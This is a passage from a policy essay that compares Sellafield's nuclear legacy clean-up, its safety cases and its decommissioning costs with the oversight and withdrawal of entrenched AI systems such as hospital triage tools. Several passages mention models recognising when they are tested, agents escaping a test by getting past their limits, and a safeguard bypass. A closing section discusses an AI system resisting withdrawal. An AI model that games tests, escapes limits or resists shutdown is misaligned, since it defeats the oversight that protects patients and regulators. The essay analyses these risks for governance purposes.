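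It is less clear how much compartment 10 can teach operators about the other 21. The company chose it partly because it was safer to disturb, and no other compartment has the same distinct layer of solid items. Operators are learning a lot there about cranes, nitrogen and skips, but less about the corroded sludge that makes up most of the silo's contents. Starting with an easy job is safer, but it teaches operators less about the hard ones. At the cladding silo, by contrast, the company chose compartment 5 because it offered the most to learn, according to the Office for Nuclear Regulation's *Sellafield Pile Fuel Cladding Silo* (2022).

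The lessons also have to reach the people planning the next compartment. When retrieval began at the swarf silo, the software for recording each load was not ready, so staff used paper forms. ONR checked that the forms were adequate, which was sensible because poor records had caused much of the problem. After its February 2026 inspection, ONR rated training, staffing and operating instructions at the silos green. It judged the swarf silo team's planning to be "a sound basis for managing future uncertainties".

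### When to look again

Safety cases go out of date, so British nuclear licensees have to review theirs periodically, normally in full about every ten years. Other waste sites do the same under different rules. For example, the operator of Britain's Low Level Waste Repository in Cumbria has replaced its 2011 environmental safety case after a comprehensive review, according to the *LLW Repository 2026 environmental safety case submission* (2026).

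A review can't always bring an old building up to standard. Forsythe (2010), a Sellafield Ltd engineer, wrote in *The Complex challenges of risk and hazard reduction* that the safety case for the First Generation Magnox Storage Pond fell short of what people might expect. It is better for a company to admit this than to hide it in the safety case, because everyone can then see the weak points and know where to set limits.

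Ten years is also a long time to wait if something changes, so operators set triggers, which are measurements or events that prompt an immediate reassessment. At the swarf silo, a water loss of more than five cubic metres a month triggers an investigation. When workers noticed a damp patch on the oldest building's wall in December 2021, the company treated it as a leak above ground until it had evidence otherwise. Its samples later suggested that the damp was probably unrelated to the silo's contents.

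### Why quiet years prove little

The silo's leak shrank after the 1970s until nobody could measure it, then came back in 2019. An engineer reviewing the silo in 2010 could have pointed to about twenty years without a measurable leak, but would have been wrong to conclude that the problem had gone away.

Quiet years are even weaker evidence about rare events, such as the once-in-1,000-years earthquake that makes the silo intolerable. The chance of getting through 60 years without one is

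0.999⁶⁰ ≈ 94%

A strong building and a weak one would both probably have survived since the 1960s, so this building's survival is almost no evidence that its walls could withstand an earthquake.

More generally, suppose that an accident has the same chance, p, of happening each year, and that n years have passed without one. Statisticians often ask how large p could be before such a quiet run became surprising, meaning that it had less than a 5% chance of happening. The limit is where

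(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3 ÷ n

Sixty years without an accident at a building rule out only accident rates above about 5% a year. Showing in the same way that the rate was below 1 in 10,000 a year would take 30,000 years without an accident. This calculation also assumes that the risk stays the same, whereas a building gets weaker as it ages.

It also matters how thoroughly anyone looked for contamination. Heneghan (2021) reports that 95% of the radioactivity that leaked from the silo is still within a few metres of the leak. That is good news, but most of the monitoring is close to the silo, with relatively few measuring points further along the groundwater's path. Engineers also did little further investigation of the ground until the 2000s.

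A clean record is worth more when a task is done often and somebody checks the results. A crane that has made 30,000 lifts without dropping a load probably drops fewer than 1 in 10,000. Many AI systems do thousands of jobs a day, so they could build a useful record quickly. But if an AI tool wrongly rejects someone's benefit claim and that person never appeals, the mistake looks the same in the records as a correct decision.

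### What is missing from an AI system's records?

An AI supplier usually has more information than Sellafield Ltd did. It may still have every file it used to train a model, but there can be too much text for anyone to read, so it may not know what the model learned from. Later changes can be harder to trace. The supplier may update the model, a software company may rewrite the model's instructions, and a hospital may change the score at which the system raises an alarm. If nobody logs these changes, people may unknowingly rely on tests of an earlier version of the system.

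Tests can also miss some behaviour because some models can recognise when someone is testing them.

Suppliers also don't know about some uses of their systems. The Air Force's contractors had trouble finding every place where their software relied on Claude, even though they had been ordered to look. A supplier that doesn't know a hospital is using its general chatbot to sort patients can't test it for that job.

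### Safety cases for AI

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, October 2024) proposed that developers of the most capable models write safety cases, much as nuclear operators do. At the time, the method was new to AI and had no settled rules. Each case would contain a safety objective, an argument that the system meets it, supporting evidence, and the conditions under which the argument holds. Reviewers would assume that a system was unsafe until the case convinced them otherwise.

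In their sketch of a case, the objective is that a model has less than a 1 in 10 million chance per year of causing an event that kills 1,000 people or more. The argument is that the model isn't capable enough to cause such an event, and the evidence comes from tests and outside experts. The case would still apply if the model later improved by up to a certain amount, but beyond that the developer would have to write a new case.

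Buhl and colleagues expected this "inability argument" to stop working as models improved. Developers would then have to show that their safeguards worked or that the model could be trusted. In 2024, nobody had well-established ways to do either. By June 2026, Anthropic was in that position with Claude Fable 5, whose public release depended on its classifiers.

Buhl and colleagues also wanted developers to keep updating the safety case after release. If the case relies on a model refusing a certain share of harmful requests, the developer should measure that share in real use, and should review the case when someone finds a new way around the safeguards. But a trigger for review is not enough by itself. The bypass Amazon reported in Fable 5 was the sort of event that should reopen a safety case, yet nobody had settled beforehand how serious a bypass had to be before anyone restricted the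 model.

Some assumptions also fail without setting off any trigger. For example, METR's review showed that a safety case that assumed OpenAI was monitoring all its agents would have been wrong from the first day, yet an incident might never have revealed the error. Someone therefore has to go back and check even the assumptions that seem too obvious to question.

In October 2025, Anthropic published something close to a late safety case for models that people were already using. The report covered the risk that its models might sabotage work or oversight, and was mainly about Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic had released in May. Anthropic judged the risk to be very low but not negligible. METR reviewed the report and agreed with the conclusion, though not with every argument for it.

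A company with a large safety staff wrote that report voluntarily. A small firm selling a hospital tool is less likely to write one unless it has to. Because the EU exempts older high-risk systems, many such firms won't have to produce comparable evidence for years, if ever.

### A late safety case for a hospital tool

Suppose 40 hospitals have used the same triage tool for six years. The supplier has changed the model several times and kept poor records, and nobody ever wrote a safety case. The hospitals can't withdraw the tool quickly, so the regulator asks for a safety case now.

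| Part of the case | What it contains |
|---|---|
| Claim | The current version gives a low ranking to fewer than 1% of patients who need urgent care |
| Evidence available | Six years of complaints, 18 months of logs, and the supplier's tests of an older version |
| Gap | The logs don't identify pregnant women, so nobody knows how well the tool ranks them |
| Interim limit | Nurses rank pregnant women by hand, and the supplier leaves the model unchanged |
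| Observation that would close the gap | The tool ranks these women too, without showing anyone, and doctors later compare its rankings with the care each woman turned out to need |

The complaints are the weakest evidence, since few patients would know to blame the software. The logs are much better because staff can run the current version on old cases overnight, without risk to anyone, and compare its answers with what happened to the patients. Sellafield's engineers can't rehearse on the real silo without risk.

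The gap needs new observations. By the 3 ÷ n rule, the doctors need to see about 300 urgent cases without a single miss before they can claim a miss rate below 1%. Each hospital sees two pregnant women a day in its emergency department, and one in ten needs urgent care. One hospital working alone would need

300 ÷ 0.2 = 1,500 days

That is more than four years, and by then the supplier would surely have changed the model, so the count would have to start again. All 40 hospitals together would need about 38 days. If the tool missed one urgent case, they would need about 475 cases in total, or roughly two months.

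Pooling the results is therefore essential, and a regulator is better placed to organise it than any one hospital. The doctors would also have to follow up women who went home, because a bad ranking is most likely to hide those patients.

The nurses may also make mistakes. The same comparison would show how often they ranked an urgent patient too low, and it might show that the tool was safer and the interim limit did harm. The regulator should be ready to lift the limit early if the figures clearly show this.

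Even a successful safety case would cover only this version of the tool, used on patients who come to these emergency departments. If a hospital started using it to sort phone calls, or the supplier retrained it, someone would have to check the argument again. Small updates might only require rerunning the old cases. A larger update could bring back the interim limit until doctors had enough new observations.

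### Is a late safety case just an excuse?

When the hospitals write their safety case, everyone involved already knows they need it to support keeping the tool. The hospitals depend on it, the supplier wants to keep selling it, and the regulator doesn't want to close emergency departments. That pressure makes it easy to collect only the evidence that supports continued use and call it a safety case.

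The nuclear record partly supports this objection. ONR wanted the swarf silo emptied long before it assessed the case for starting, and none of its 11 specialist assessments opposed the work. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that critics think safety cases can create a false sense of assurance, and they found little hard evidence that the method works, although most practitioners believe it does.

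A late safety case should decide how people use the system now, not whether they were right to adopt it. The silo case led the company to lock off a valve and record possible uranium containers, and ONR sent the fire safety argument back for more evidence. None of this stopped the project, but it probably made the project safer.

A regulator can make excuses harder to write by asking the hospitals to state, before they see any results, which results would count against their case. They might agree that nurses will keep ranking by hand if the miss rate is above 1%, and that the hospitals will start moving to another system if it is above 3%. Someone who neither sells nor uses the tool should check the results. If the finished case lists no gaps and no new limits, the regulator should be suspicious, because a system with six years of poor records almost certainly has gaps and needs new limits.

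A frank safety case can be used against whoever writes it. Buhl and colleagues suggest that regulators could use safety cases to judge afterwards whether a developer was negligent. An account of what a hospital never checked would also help anyone suing it, so its lawyers may advise it to write as little as possible. The regulator could promise not to penalise gaps that a hospital reports itself, and to penalise hidden ones heavily. This would spare some careless hospitals a penalty, and it wouldn't stop patients from suing, but without some such promise the regulator might never hear about the pregnant women.

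## Who pays for decades of remediation, and what should be settled in advance?

Taxpayers will pay for most of the clean-up at Sellafield, and the expected cost is still rising. The March 2024 forecast was £136 billion, with completion in 2125. After adjusting for inflation, that was £21.4 billion (18.8%) more than the March 2019 forecast.

The forecast has since risen again. The NDA put the cost of the remaining work at £151.2 billion in March 2025 and £190.7 billion in March 2026, and it now expects to finish in 2145. Each figure uses the prices of its own date, so inflation explains some of the rise since 2024 but little of the latest increase. In the year to March 2026, planners added £40.1 billion to the estimate on top of inflation, more than 14 times the roughly £2.8 billion that Sellafield spent that year.

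### Why the estimate keeps rising

Planners originally had to guess how fast machines would empty silos that nobody had opened. They are now replacing those guesses with the slower speeds that workers actually achieve. The NDA now assumes in its accounts that emptying the ponds and silos will finish between 2054 and 2059, rather than in 2046 as it assumed before. Recent construction has also cost more than expected, so planners have raised their cost estimates for similar future work. The site's electrical distribution system added another £7.7 billion.

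The biggest increases in estimated cost come from detailed reviews. The National Audit Office found that most of the rise between 2019 and 2024 came from a detailed review in 2021–22, and the next one produced the £40.1 billion figure. In 2023–24, the NDA also stopped counting on £9.1 billion of efficiency savings at Sellafield.

In principle, the NDA's estimates are as likely to be too high as too low, so reviews should lower the figure about as often as they raise it. Two large increases in a row don't prove that the method is biased, but they are a reason to expect a third. In 2024, the NDA estimated the cost at £136 billion, with a possible range of £116 billion to £253 billion, which extends much further above the estimate than below it.

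Delay is expensive because the site needs guards, power and maintenance whether or not anyone is emptying a silo. Yet it can look cheap in the accounts. Accountants "discount" future spending, which means they count a pound spent later as less than a pound spent today. At 3% a year, close to the Treasury's current long-term rate after inflation, £1 billion spent in 80 years' time counts as only

£1 billion ÷ 1.03⁸⁰ ≈ £94 million

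Nuclear Restoration Services, the NDA company dismantling Britain's older reactor sites, for example, moved its finishing date from 2110 to 2130, mainly because it expects less money in the early years. Its undiscounted cost estimate rose by £5.9 billion, but its discounted estimate fell by £0.5 billion. Across all the NDA's sites, the undiscounted estimate rose by 22% in the year to March 2026, from £222 billion to £272 billion. The discounted figure on the balance sheet rose by only 2%, partly because the Treasury had changed its discount rates. A minister who looked only at the balance sheet could easily miss the increase, or conclude that postponing work saves money.

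### People, budgets and worn-out plants

In 2021, Sellafield Ltd agreed with the Treasury to cut its workforce from 11,600 to 9,100 by 2031, without a plan showing that it could do this safely. The following year, its own safety team warned that the site was becoming less safe. Managers frequently had to shut buildings because they had too few trained people to run them, which had been very rare before the pandemic. Buildings are often more dangerous during shutdown and restart, so the shortages added risk as well as delay. In October 2023, the company's board abandoned the cuts and raised its workforce limit to 12,000 without discussing it with the Treasury.

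Finding those people is difficult. A third of Sellafield's workforce can retire within ten years, and the British nuclear industry must double its recruitment rate to hire the 40,000 people it needs by 2030. Even so, the NDA group has been running temporary voluntary exit schemes, because its 2025 funding settlement requires savings on running costs. The 2021 agreement is a good reason to check whether these schemes removed posts that were still needed.

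Tight budgets tend to delay work that would save money later. When Sellafield reviewed its spending plans for 2022–23, it found only £129 million of work, about 5% of the total, that it could defer or cancel. Most of its money goes on legal duties and the worst hazards. In 2023–24, it spent just £107 million on decommissioning and demolishing buildings, although every building left standing needs maintenance. The National Audit Office recommended exploring longer-term budgets. The 2025 settlement makes planning easier because it covers the years to 2029–30, but the NDA has still deferred work it couldn't afford.

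Approvals for the largest projects take most of a year, and lost time is expensive. Sellafield expects to gain three and a half years at the swarf silo by packing boxes more fully, which could save around £1 billion. That is nearly £300 million for each year gained, although part of the saving comes from needing fewer boxes.

The plants that treat the waste are wearing out too. The Waste Vitrification Plant, which turns highly radioactive liquid into glass, has to process 130 cubic metres a year to finish by 2039, after which Sellafield will find it increasingly hard to keep the plant running. The plant processed 100 cubic metres in 2023–24, after averaging 39 a year over the previous three years. If treatment plants fail before the silos are empty, Sellafield may have to spend hundreds of millions of pounds on new ones to treat a fairly small amount of waste. Treated waste also has to be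 stored, and each decade of delay to the permanent underground store could mean building another temporary one for £500 million to £760 million.

These problems feed one another. Slow retrieval keeps old plants running longer, old plants break down more often, and the breakdowns slow retrieval further.

### How the bill reached taxpayers

The governments that built Sellafield in a hurry did not set aside nearly enough money to dismantle it. The state has since committed to paying for the clean-up of the NDA's sites. The money comes from the Consolidated Fund, the government's main account (Department for Energy Security and Net Zero, *Statement of Nuclear Decommissioning Funding Account 2025-26*, 2026). In 2025–26, the government provided about £3.1 billion, and the NDA earned another £1.0 billion, mostly from managing waste and used fuel. Decommissioning is one of the government's largest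 future costs. UKGI's *Annual Report on the UK Government's Contingent Liabilities 2026* (2026) puts the combined expected cost of decommissioning and NHS negligence claims at £185 billion, almost 70% of the total for all the liabilities it covers.

Taxpayers took on the risk for a later group of reactors when British Energy, which the government had privatised in 1996, came close to insolvency in 2002. As part of the rescue, the government promised to cover any shortfall in the Nuclear Liabilities Fund, which pays to decommission the company's eight stations. The fund also received a claim on the company's cash, which it later converted into shares and sold for £2.3 billion and £4.4 billion.

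The Nuclear Liabilities Fund's *Annual Report and Accounts 2025* (2025) puts the fund's assets at about £20.7 billion in March 2025. About £16 billion was in the National Loans Fund, a government account, so in effect one part of the state owed the money to another. Setting this money aside still reduced what the government had to borrow elsewhere, but taxpayers will have to provide the cash when decommissioning bills are due. The Nuclear Liabilities Fund also has no direct control over those costs, which depend on how the NDA and the stations' current owner, EDF, carry out the work.

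Even this arrangement is changing. Hunterston B passed to the NDA in April 2026, the first of the eight stations to do so, with the fund still paying, according to the Nuclear Liabilities Fund's *Hunterston B becomes first UK AGR Site to transfer to Government* (2026). Three months later, MPs wrote to two senior officials about a decision "to no longer pre-fund decommissioning" (the Public Accounts Committee's *Letter to the Permanent Secretary at HM Treasury* (2026)). If the government pays each bill as it arrives, these stations will compete with Sellafield for the same tight budgets.

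### Making new power stations pay in advance

Since the Energy Act 2008, an operator in Britain has needed the government's approval for a "funded decommissioning programme" before building a nuclear power station. The programme has to describe how the operator will dismantle the station and deal with its waste, estimate the cost, and explain where the money will come from. The operator pays into a separate fund, which should survive if the company goes bankrupt. As the costs become clearer, the operator revises the estimate and adjusts its payments.

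In *Departmental Contingent Liability Notification*, Shanks (2025) told Parliament that the programme for Sizewell C, the latest example, aims to make it very unlikely that taxpayers will have to pay. Electricity customers will provide the money through their bills, under an arrangement called a "regulated asset base". If the protections failed completely, taxpayers could have to pay the whole cost of decommissioning, which the government estimates at up to £12 billion in 2022 prices. It considers this highly unlikely.

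A smaller shortfall is easier to imagine. Suppose a station will run for 60 years and cost £12 billion to decommission at the end, and its fund earns 2% a year above inflation. The operator would need to pay in about £105 million a year. These payments are illustrative and are not Sizewell C's.

| What happens | Effect on the fund |
|---|---|
| Everything goes to plan | It reaches £12 billion in year 60 |
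| The station closes after 30 years | It holds £4.3 billion, about 36% of the cost |
| The fund earns 1% a year | It falls £3.4 billion short |
| In year 50, planners raise the estimate by a quarter | Payments must rise to £379 million a year for the last decade |

Closing halfway through leaves the fund with much less than half the money, because the early payments have had less time to grow. The rise in year 50 is about as large as the 26% that planners added to Sellafield's estimate in a single year. A modern reactor should be much easier to dismantle than a silo with no way to get the waste out, so its estimate may well prove more accurate. But the operator has a strong incentive to prefer a low estimate while it is selling electricity, and the Public Accounts Committee's *Sizewell C* (2026) confirms that taxpayers would cover any final shortfall.

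A full fund doesn't guarantee that the work gets done, either. American power companies paid into a Nuclear Waste Fund in return for the federal government's promise to start taking their used fuel by 1998. The government still has nowhere to put it, according to the Center on Global Energy Policy (2026), so the fuel remains at the reactor sites and the government is in breach of its contracts.

The British system is still a clear improvement on Sellafield's. It requires a cost estimate before construction begins, and it collects money while the station is earning revenue. It also requires designers to consider how the station will be dismantled, which may save more than the fund does.

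### What would remediation of an AI system involve?

A deployer that has to replace an entrenched AI system faces a large bill, even though there is no radioactive waste to clean up. It must rebuild the connections to its other software, retrain its staff and find out what the old system got wrong. It also needs people who understand the old system until the last user has switched to the new one. There are few public figures on the cost of withdrawing AI systems, so the best evidence comes from older computer systems.

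Connections to other systems are usually the first problem, as the Pentagon found when it replaced Claude. Banks have had worse experiences with ordinary software. In April 2018, the British bank TSB moved about five million customers from the computer system of its former owner, Lloyds, to a new one, most of them over a single weekend. Lloyds had agreed to contribute £450 million to the move. But many customers could not get into their accounts, and the bank took until December to return to normal. The failure cost TSB £330 million that year, and regulators later fined it £48.65 million.

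TSB's changeover failed even though the bank had set money aside, because it had not shown that the new system could cope. Moving a few branches at a time might have worked better, although running two systems side by side is expensive. A deployer replacing an AI system this way would have to pay both suppliers, and staff to compare the two systems' answers, until the changeover was finished. Like the cost of guards and electricity at Sellafield, these costs continue for every month the project is late.

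Rebuilding human skill can take longer than rebuilding software. In the years before it introduced the Phoenix pay system in 2016, Canada's federal government replaced about 1,200 pay advisers' posts across 46 departments with about 550 in a new pay centre. Phoenix then paid tens of thousands of civil servants too much, too little or nothing. The government had to recruit hundreds more pay staff, but many people who knew each department's rules had left. A hospital whose nurses no longer triage patients themselves would have a similar problem, with more serious consequences.

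Remediation also includes correcting the old system's past mistakes. Australia's "Robodebt" scheme used automated income averaging to calculate welfare overpayments, often wrongly. The government abandoned the method in 2019. In 2021, a court approved a settlement covering about A$1.76 billion in debts unlawfully claimed from 433,000 people. The government had collected A$751 million of that. Officials could at least look up whom they had billed and how much each person had paid.

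The 40 hospitals in the earlier triage example could not do that for most of their patients. If each ranks 300 patients a day, together they have produced about 26 million rankings in six years. Their logs cover only the last 18 months, or about 6.6 million rankings, so nobody can trace the other three quarters. Suppose that software picks out the most suspicious 1% of the logged cases and a doctor spends ten minutes on each:

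6.6 million × 1% × 10 minutes ≈ 11,000 hours

That is more than six years' work for one doctor, or about seven weeks for 40. It is affordable and could find patients who still need treatment, but no amount of money would recover the missing logs.

The deployer also needs to keep people who understand the old system until this checking is finished. They are the most likely to leave, because they know their jobs are ending. A retention bonus for a few engineers would be cheap compared with losing the only person who knows why someone changed an alarm threshold four years ago.

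### What to require before dependence sets in

The earlier test for a safe withdrawal compared how long it takes to get a substitute running with how much notice users receive and how long they can cope without either system. Several kinds of advance requirement would shorten the first of these times or lengthen one of the other two.

An exit plan reduces the time needed to switch. It should list every place where the organisation uses the system, name a substitute and explain how to move the data. People write such plans optimistically, so somebody also has to test them. A hospital could run one department on the substitute for a day each quarter. A plan that works only with help from the supplier's engineers should fail the test, since they may not be available in an emergency.

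Users who keep their expertise can cope for longer without the AI system. A rule could require them to keep enough trained staff to run a reduced service by hand, and to give those staff regular practice. This would use up some of the savings that made the system attractive. For example, if a system would let a hospital cut ten posts but the rule required it to keep two, the hospital could still cut eight.

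Advance notice gives users more time to switch to another model. Anthropic's published policy has been to give customers at least 60 days' notice before it retires a publicly released model. That is plenty for a drafting assistant but would have been far too little for the Pentagon. A regulator could require a longer period for models that support essential services, with an exception for dangerous faults. Suppliers would object that an old model ties up computers and staff they need for new ones, but they could reasonably charge the users who want it kept.

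Limits on concentration address a different weakness. Forty hospitals may each have a good plan to switch to the same second supplier, which has room for only five new customers. The second product may also share a model with the first, a danger Sienicki and Sienicki point to. A strict cap on market share would be crude, because it could force some hospitals to use a worse tool. It would probably be better to require essential services to keep fallbacks that use a different model, and to ask second suppliers how many customers they could take at once.

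Finally, a supplier may run out of money. A regulator could require it to put funds in trust to keep the service going during the changeover. If a triage tool costs £200,000 a month to run and its users need six months to leave, the reserve would be £1.2 million. That reserve wouldn't be enough if the tool's engineers had gone and its underlying model belonged to another company, so the supplier would also have to store its software and instructions with a third party. Somebody also needs the legal right to take over. An AI supplier would need a much smaller version of the special administration provided for in the Sizewell C agreements, in which, broadly, an administrator keeps an essential service going while dealing with the company's debts.

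### Do financial regulators already do this?

Banks depended on outside technology companies long before they used AI, and their regulators already have rules for this dependence. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied since January 2025 to banks, insurers and other financial firms. A firm must keep a register of its technology contracts and consider, before it signs one, whether the supplier would be hard to replace. For services that support critical or important functions, the firm must write, test and review an exit plan, and the contract must require the supplier to keep the service running during a transition period. These rules cover digital services generally, so they also apply when a bank uses a supplier's AI model for such a function.

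DORA also lets the EU's financial authorities supervise technology companies that the whole sector depends on. Their first list, published in November 2025, named 19 critical suppliers, including Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft. OpenAI and Anthropic were not on it, although many firms access AI models through the listed cloud companies.

The supervisors can inspect a critical supplier and make recommendations, but they can't order the supplier to follow them. If it refuses, national regulators can, as a last resort, make banks suspend or end their use of the service. That threat has the same weakness as any shutdown order, because the banks' customers would suffer first. The supervisors can also fine a supplier that won't cooperate with their investigations up to 1% of its average daily turnover, every day for up to six months, which adds up to less than two days' turnover.

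Britain's version gives regulators firmer powers, but the government has been slower to apply it. Under rules in force since January 2025, a supplier that the Treasury designates a "critical third party" must test how it would cope with severe disruption, report serious incidents, and have arrangements for ending a service in an orderly way, including a transfer to another supplier where appropriate. It makes sense to put these duties on the supplier, because a small bank can't make Amazon run such tests. In October 2025, an outage at Amazon's cloud business disrupted several British banks. In January 2026, MPs on the Treasury Committee complained that the Treasury had not yet designated any suppliers and urged it to include AI and cloud companies.

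Neither regime covers hospitals or government offices, but both are useful models for them. DORA's register may be the best part to copy. The Air Force's contractors had to search for Claude after the order to remove it, whereas a bank with a good register could look up most of its uses of Claude the same day. Testing is the weak point, because a bank can hold a meeting about its exit plan and call that a test, and a supervisor with thousands of firms to oversee may not notice.

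### Are such duties worth the cost?

Most AI systems will never become entrenched, so a rule that treats all of them like nuclear power stations would waste a lot of money. The rule could also make dependence worse. Large suppliers can easily afford reserves and lawyers, but a small competitor might leave the market, and users would then have fewer substitutes.

The trade-off can be written simply. Let p be the chance that a deployer comes to depend on a system, q the chance that it then has to withdraw the system, S the saving if it has prepared, and c the cost of preparing. Preparation is worthwhile if

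p × q × S > c

Suppose that regular exit tests cost an organisation £300,000 over ten years. If it becomes dependent, it has a 10% chance of having to withdraw the system in that time. An unprepared withdrawal would cost £20 million and a prepared one £2 million, so S is £18 million. The tests then pay for themselves if p is above

£300,000 ÷ (10% × £18 million) ≈ 17%

These numbers are invented, but the result seems about right. The chance of dependence is probably well below 17% for a council with a drafting assistant, which should be left alone, and well above it, probably, for a busy emergency department with a triage tool. The calculation also leaves out injuries to patients, which would justify testing at a lower chance of dependence. If a widely shared model had a fault, many organisations would withdraw it at once, when substitutes and engineers would be hardest to find, and S would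 rise for all of them.

The chance of dependence also changes over time, and few people can predict it when they buy a system. A regulator could therefore wait for a clear warning sign before requiring the expensive measures. The best sign may be a plan to cut the staff who could still do the work by hand. Before a hospital cut those posts, it would have to show that its fallback worked without them. Under such a rule, Canada would have had to prove that Phoenix could pay people before it let the pay advisers go.

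Some measures, such as keeping logs and recording changes to the system, need to start before any warning sign appears, because a later rule can't recover the missing information. Keeping these records costs little if it starts on the first day, so every deployer that uses AI in decisions about people should keep them, even if it expects to replace the system within a year.

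## Where does the comparison between nuclear sites and AI fail?

Most of the evidence so far on dangers that closure cannot remove comes from one site, Sellafield in Cumbria. AI differs from radioactive waste in ways that make some of the site's lessons useless and others more important.

Researchers often compare AI with nuclear technology, but usually not with legacy sites. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that use nuclear history to make recommendations about AI and sorts them into four areas.

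| Area | Nuclear history used | Typical lesson for AI | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early control of a new technology | Efforts by scientists and diplomats from 1938 to 1951 | Rivals will reject a plan that locks in one country's lead | It happened only once |
| International security | Deterrence and the arms race | Fear of sabotage might stop a state from seeking dominance | AI has many uses, whereas a bomb has one |
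| International institutions | The IAEA and arms treaties | Inspectors should track chips because software is hard to check | The IAEA has itself struggled to enforce its rules |
| Safety rules within a country | Reactor regulation, incident reporting and liability law | Developers should have to prove that risks are low enough | Models are opaque, and safety goals can be vague |

The last area is the closest to Sellafield, and Hatz describes the work in it as fairly new and quite optimistic. But no title in her reference list mentions waste, clean-up or decommissioning. The optimism may come from studying the easier part of nuclear regulation, where a company wants permission for something and the regulator can refuse.

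Some critics think the two fields are too different to compare. Hatz replies that nuclear history can supply concepts, warnings and bold ideas even where its policies would not work for AI, and that learning why a policy would not work is also useful. That is fair, but almost any comparison would meet that standard. Her review also excluded works that made no recommendation for AI, so it probably missed researchers who studied the nuclear record and found nothing to recommend.

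In October 2026, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) decided to let companies support licence applications with data from government demonstration reactors. According to *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing* (2026), applicants must identify any differences in design, site or hazards that could affect safety. Anyone applying lessons from Sellafield to AI should likewise identify the differences between the two that could affect safety.

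### Waste follows known physics

Caesium-137, one of the main radioactive substances in old nuclear waste, loses half its radioactivity about every 30 years, so caesium that went into a silo in 1966 has about a quarter of its radioactivity left. The waste can also corrode, give off hydrogen or catch fire, but it never changes its behaviour in response to what people do.

AI systems are much less predictable than nuclear sites because a supplier can retrain a model, a hospital can put it to a new use, and an agent can take actions nobody expected. A system can also become more dangerous without anyone changing it, because attackers look for the weakest safeguard and tell one another when they find it. A weak wall, by contrast, does not make an earthquake more likely.

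This weakens the case for calculating risk over 30 years, as in the silo example, because nobody can predict an AI system's risk that far ahead. It also adds to the case for logging every change and agreeing in advance what should trigger a new review.

AI systems also change faster than nuclear sites. GPT-4o spent less than two years in ChatGPT, so a nuclear-style review every ten years could have missed it. In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock expect AI to be unusually hard to regulate, partly because people misjudge exponential growth. For example, the International Energy Agency predicted for over a decade that the growth of solar power would level off or fall, while the industry grew by roughly 25% a year. At that rate, an industry becomes about nine times as large in ten years.

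An organisation's dependence on AI usually changes more slowly than the models it uses. A hospital might use three different models in five years and still have the same rota, the same contract and the same shortage of nurses who can rank patients without one. Nuclear timescales are therefore a poor guide to how long a model stays in use, but a better guide to how long the hospital will depend on AI.

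### Software can go back, and it can be everywhere

If a new triage tool fails, the hospital may be able to return to the old one within a day, provided the supplier has kept it. Workers removing waste from a silo can stop and shut the door, but they can't put the waste back as it was. A bank or hospital therefore has less reason to accept a long period of extra risk while it replaces a system. ONR's practice of working in small stages suits AI systems even better than nuclear sites, because each stage is easy to reverse.

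Going back to the old version does not bring back former staff, restore lost skills or correct decisions the new tool has already made. The old version also still has the fault that made the hospital replace it.

When many sites use copies of the same AI system, one fault can affect them all at once, a problem that the silos don't have. Suppose a triage tool has a 2% chance each year of developing a serious fault. If 40 hospitals each used an unrelated tool, there would be a 55% chance of a fault somewhere, but only about a 1 in 7,000 chance that six or more hospitals had one in the same year. If all 40 used the same tool, there would be a 2% chance that every one of them had the fault. The average number of affected hospitals is 0.8 a year in both cases. But a hospital in trouble can usually send patients to its neighbours, which wouldn't be possible if all 40 were in trouble at once. This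 strengthens the case for a fallback that uses a different model.

Copies of an AI model still need computers to run on. An article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024) points out that large language models, like nuclear explosions, require finite physical inputs. A government that controls access to chips can therefore limit who runs the largest models. Chip controls would do little about a small model already running on a hospital's own machine.

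### One site and thousands of users

At Sellafield, the state owns the site, one company holds the licence, and the six main organisations can meet in one room. A triage tool might involve an American model, a European software company and 40 British hospitals. Getting them all to agree on priorities would be much harder, and a regulator could not know every hospital as well as ONR knows the swarf silo.

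A regulator would still need to look at some of the organisations that use AI models. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Mission critical* (2023) warns that many risks come from how an AI system works in a particular setting, rather than from the abilities of the underlying model. It also notes that only a handful of companies are competitive at the leading edge. A regulator could therefore supervise the main suppliers closely, roughly as ONR does Sellafield Ltd, and inspect a sample of the organisations that use their models.

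An AI regulator also benefits from having many private suppliers to oversee. Fines hurt them more than they hurt a state-owned company, and the regulator may be able to help customers switch to a competitor, which ONR can't do at Sellafield.

The Spectator Australia's *How should AI be regulated?* (2025) opposes having a single regulator for all AI. Each industry has its own electrical rules, and no government set up a Department of Electricity to write one code for houses, aircraft and toasters. Separate regulators suit entrenched AI quite well, since a health regulator knows best what happens when nurses lose a triage tool. But a health regulator might not notice that hospitals, banks and the benefits office all depend on the same model, so somebody would have to keep a common register.

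A licence also makes clear who is responsible for a nuclear site. Britain introduced licensing fairly early, but Sellafield's oldest pond and its cladding silo were already in use by then. Parliament first required nuclear site licences in 1959, two years after the Windscale fire, and it exempted the state's Atomic Energy Authority, which ran Sellafield.

This is mildly encouraging for AI, because it shows that the law can make someone responsible for an existing danger. Doing so would be harder if hospitals, like some of the Air Force's contractors, didn't know which of their software relied on the model.

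### What if the system resists being stopped?

ONR can publish its plans for emptying a silo years in advance because the waste can't react to them. An AI system might work against a plan to withdraw it if staying in operation helped it complete its task. Experience at Sellafield doesn't show how to oversee such a system. The agents that escaped from OpenAI's test in July 2026 got past limits that people had set for them, which is a related ability but not the same as refusing to be switched off.

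Some of the earlier advice could backfire here. Notice of a withdrawal gives users time to prepare, but it could give the system time too. A regulator that suspects resistance may have to withdraw the system without warning. The test for a safe withdrawal, N + H ≥ R, then becomes

H ≥ R

The emergency department in the earlier example would therefore need a fallback running within two hours. Withdrawing the system in stages has a similar drawback, because each stage could reveal what comes next.

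Evidence of good behaviour is also weaker for AI systems than for nuclear sites. The 3 ÷ n rule assumes that a system behaves the same way in tests as in ordinary use. A system that recognised tests could pass 300 of them and still behave badly with real patients. Records of real use are better evidence, as long as the system can't alter them.

Companies face a similar problem when they dismiss a computer administrator they don't trust. They may cut off the person's accounts before telling them, which works only if somebody else can take over the computers immediately. Likewise, the organisation should not rely on a suspect AI system to monitor itself or manage the move to its replacement. Regular practice working without the system becomes more valuable, because there may be no time to practise once someone suspects a problem.

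### How much can so few sites prove?

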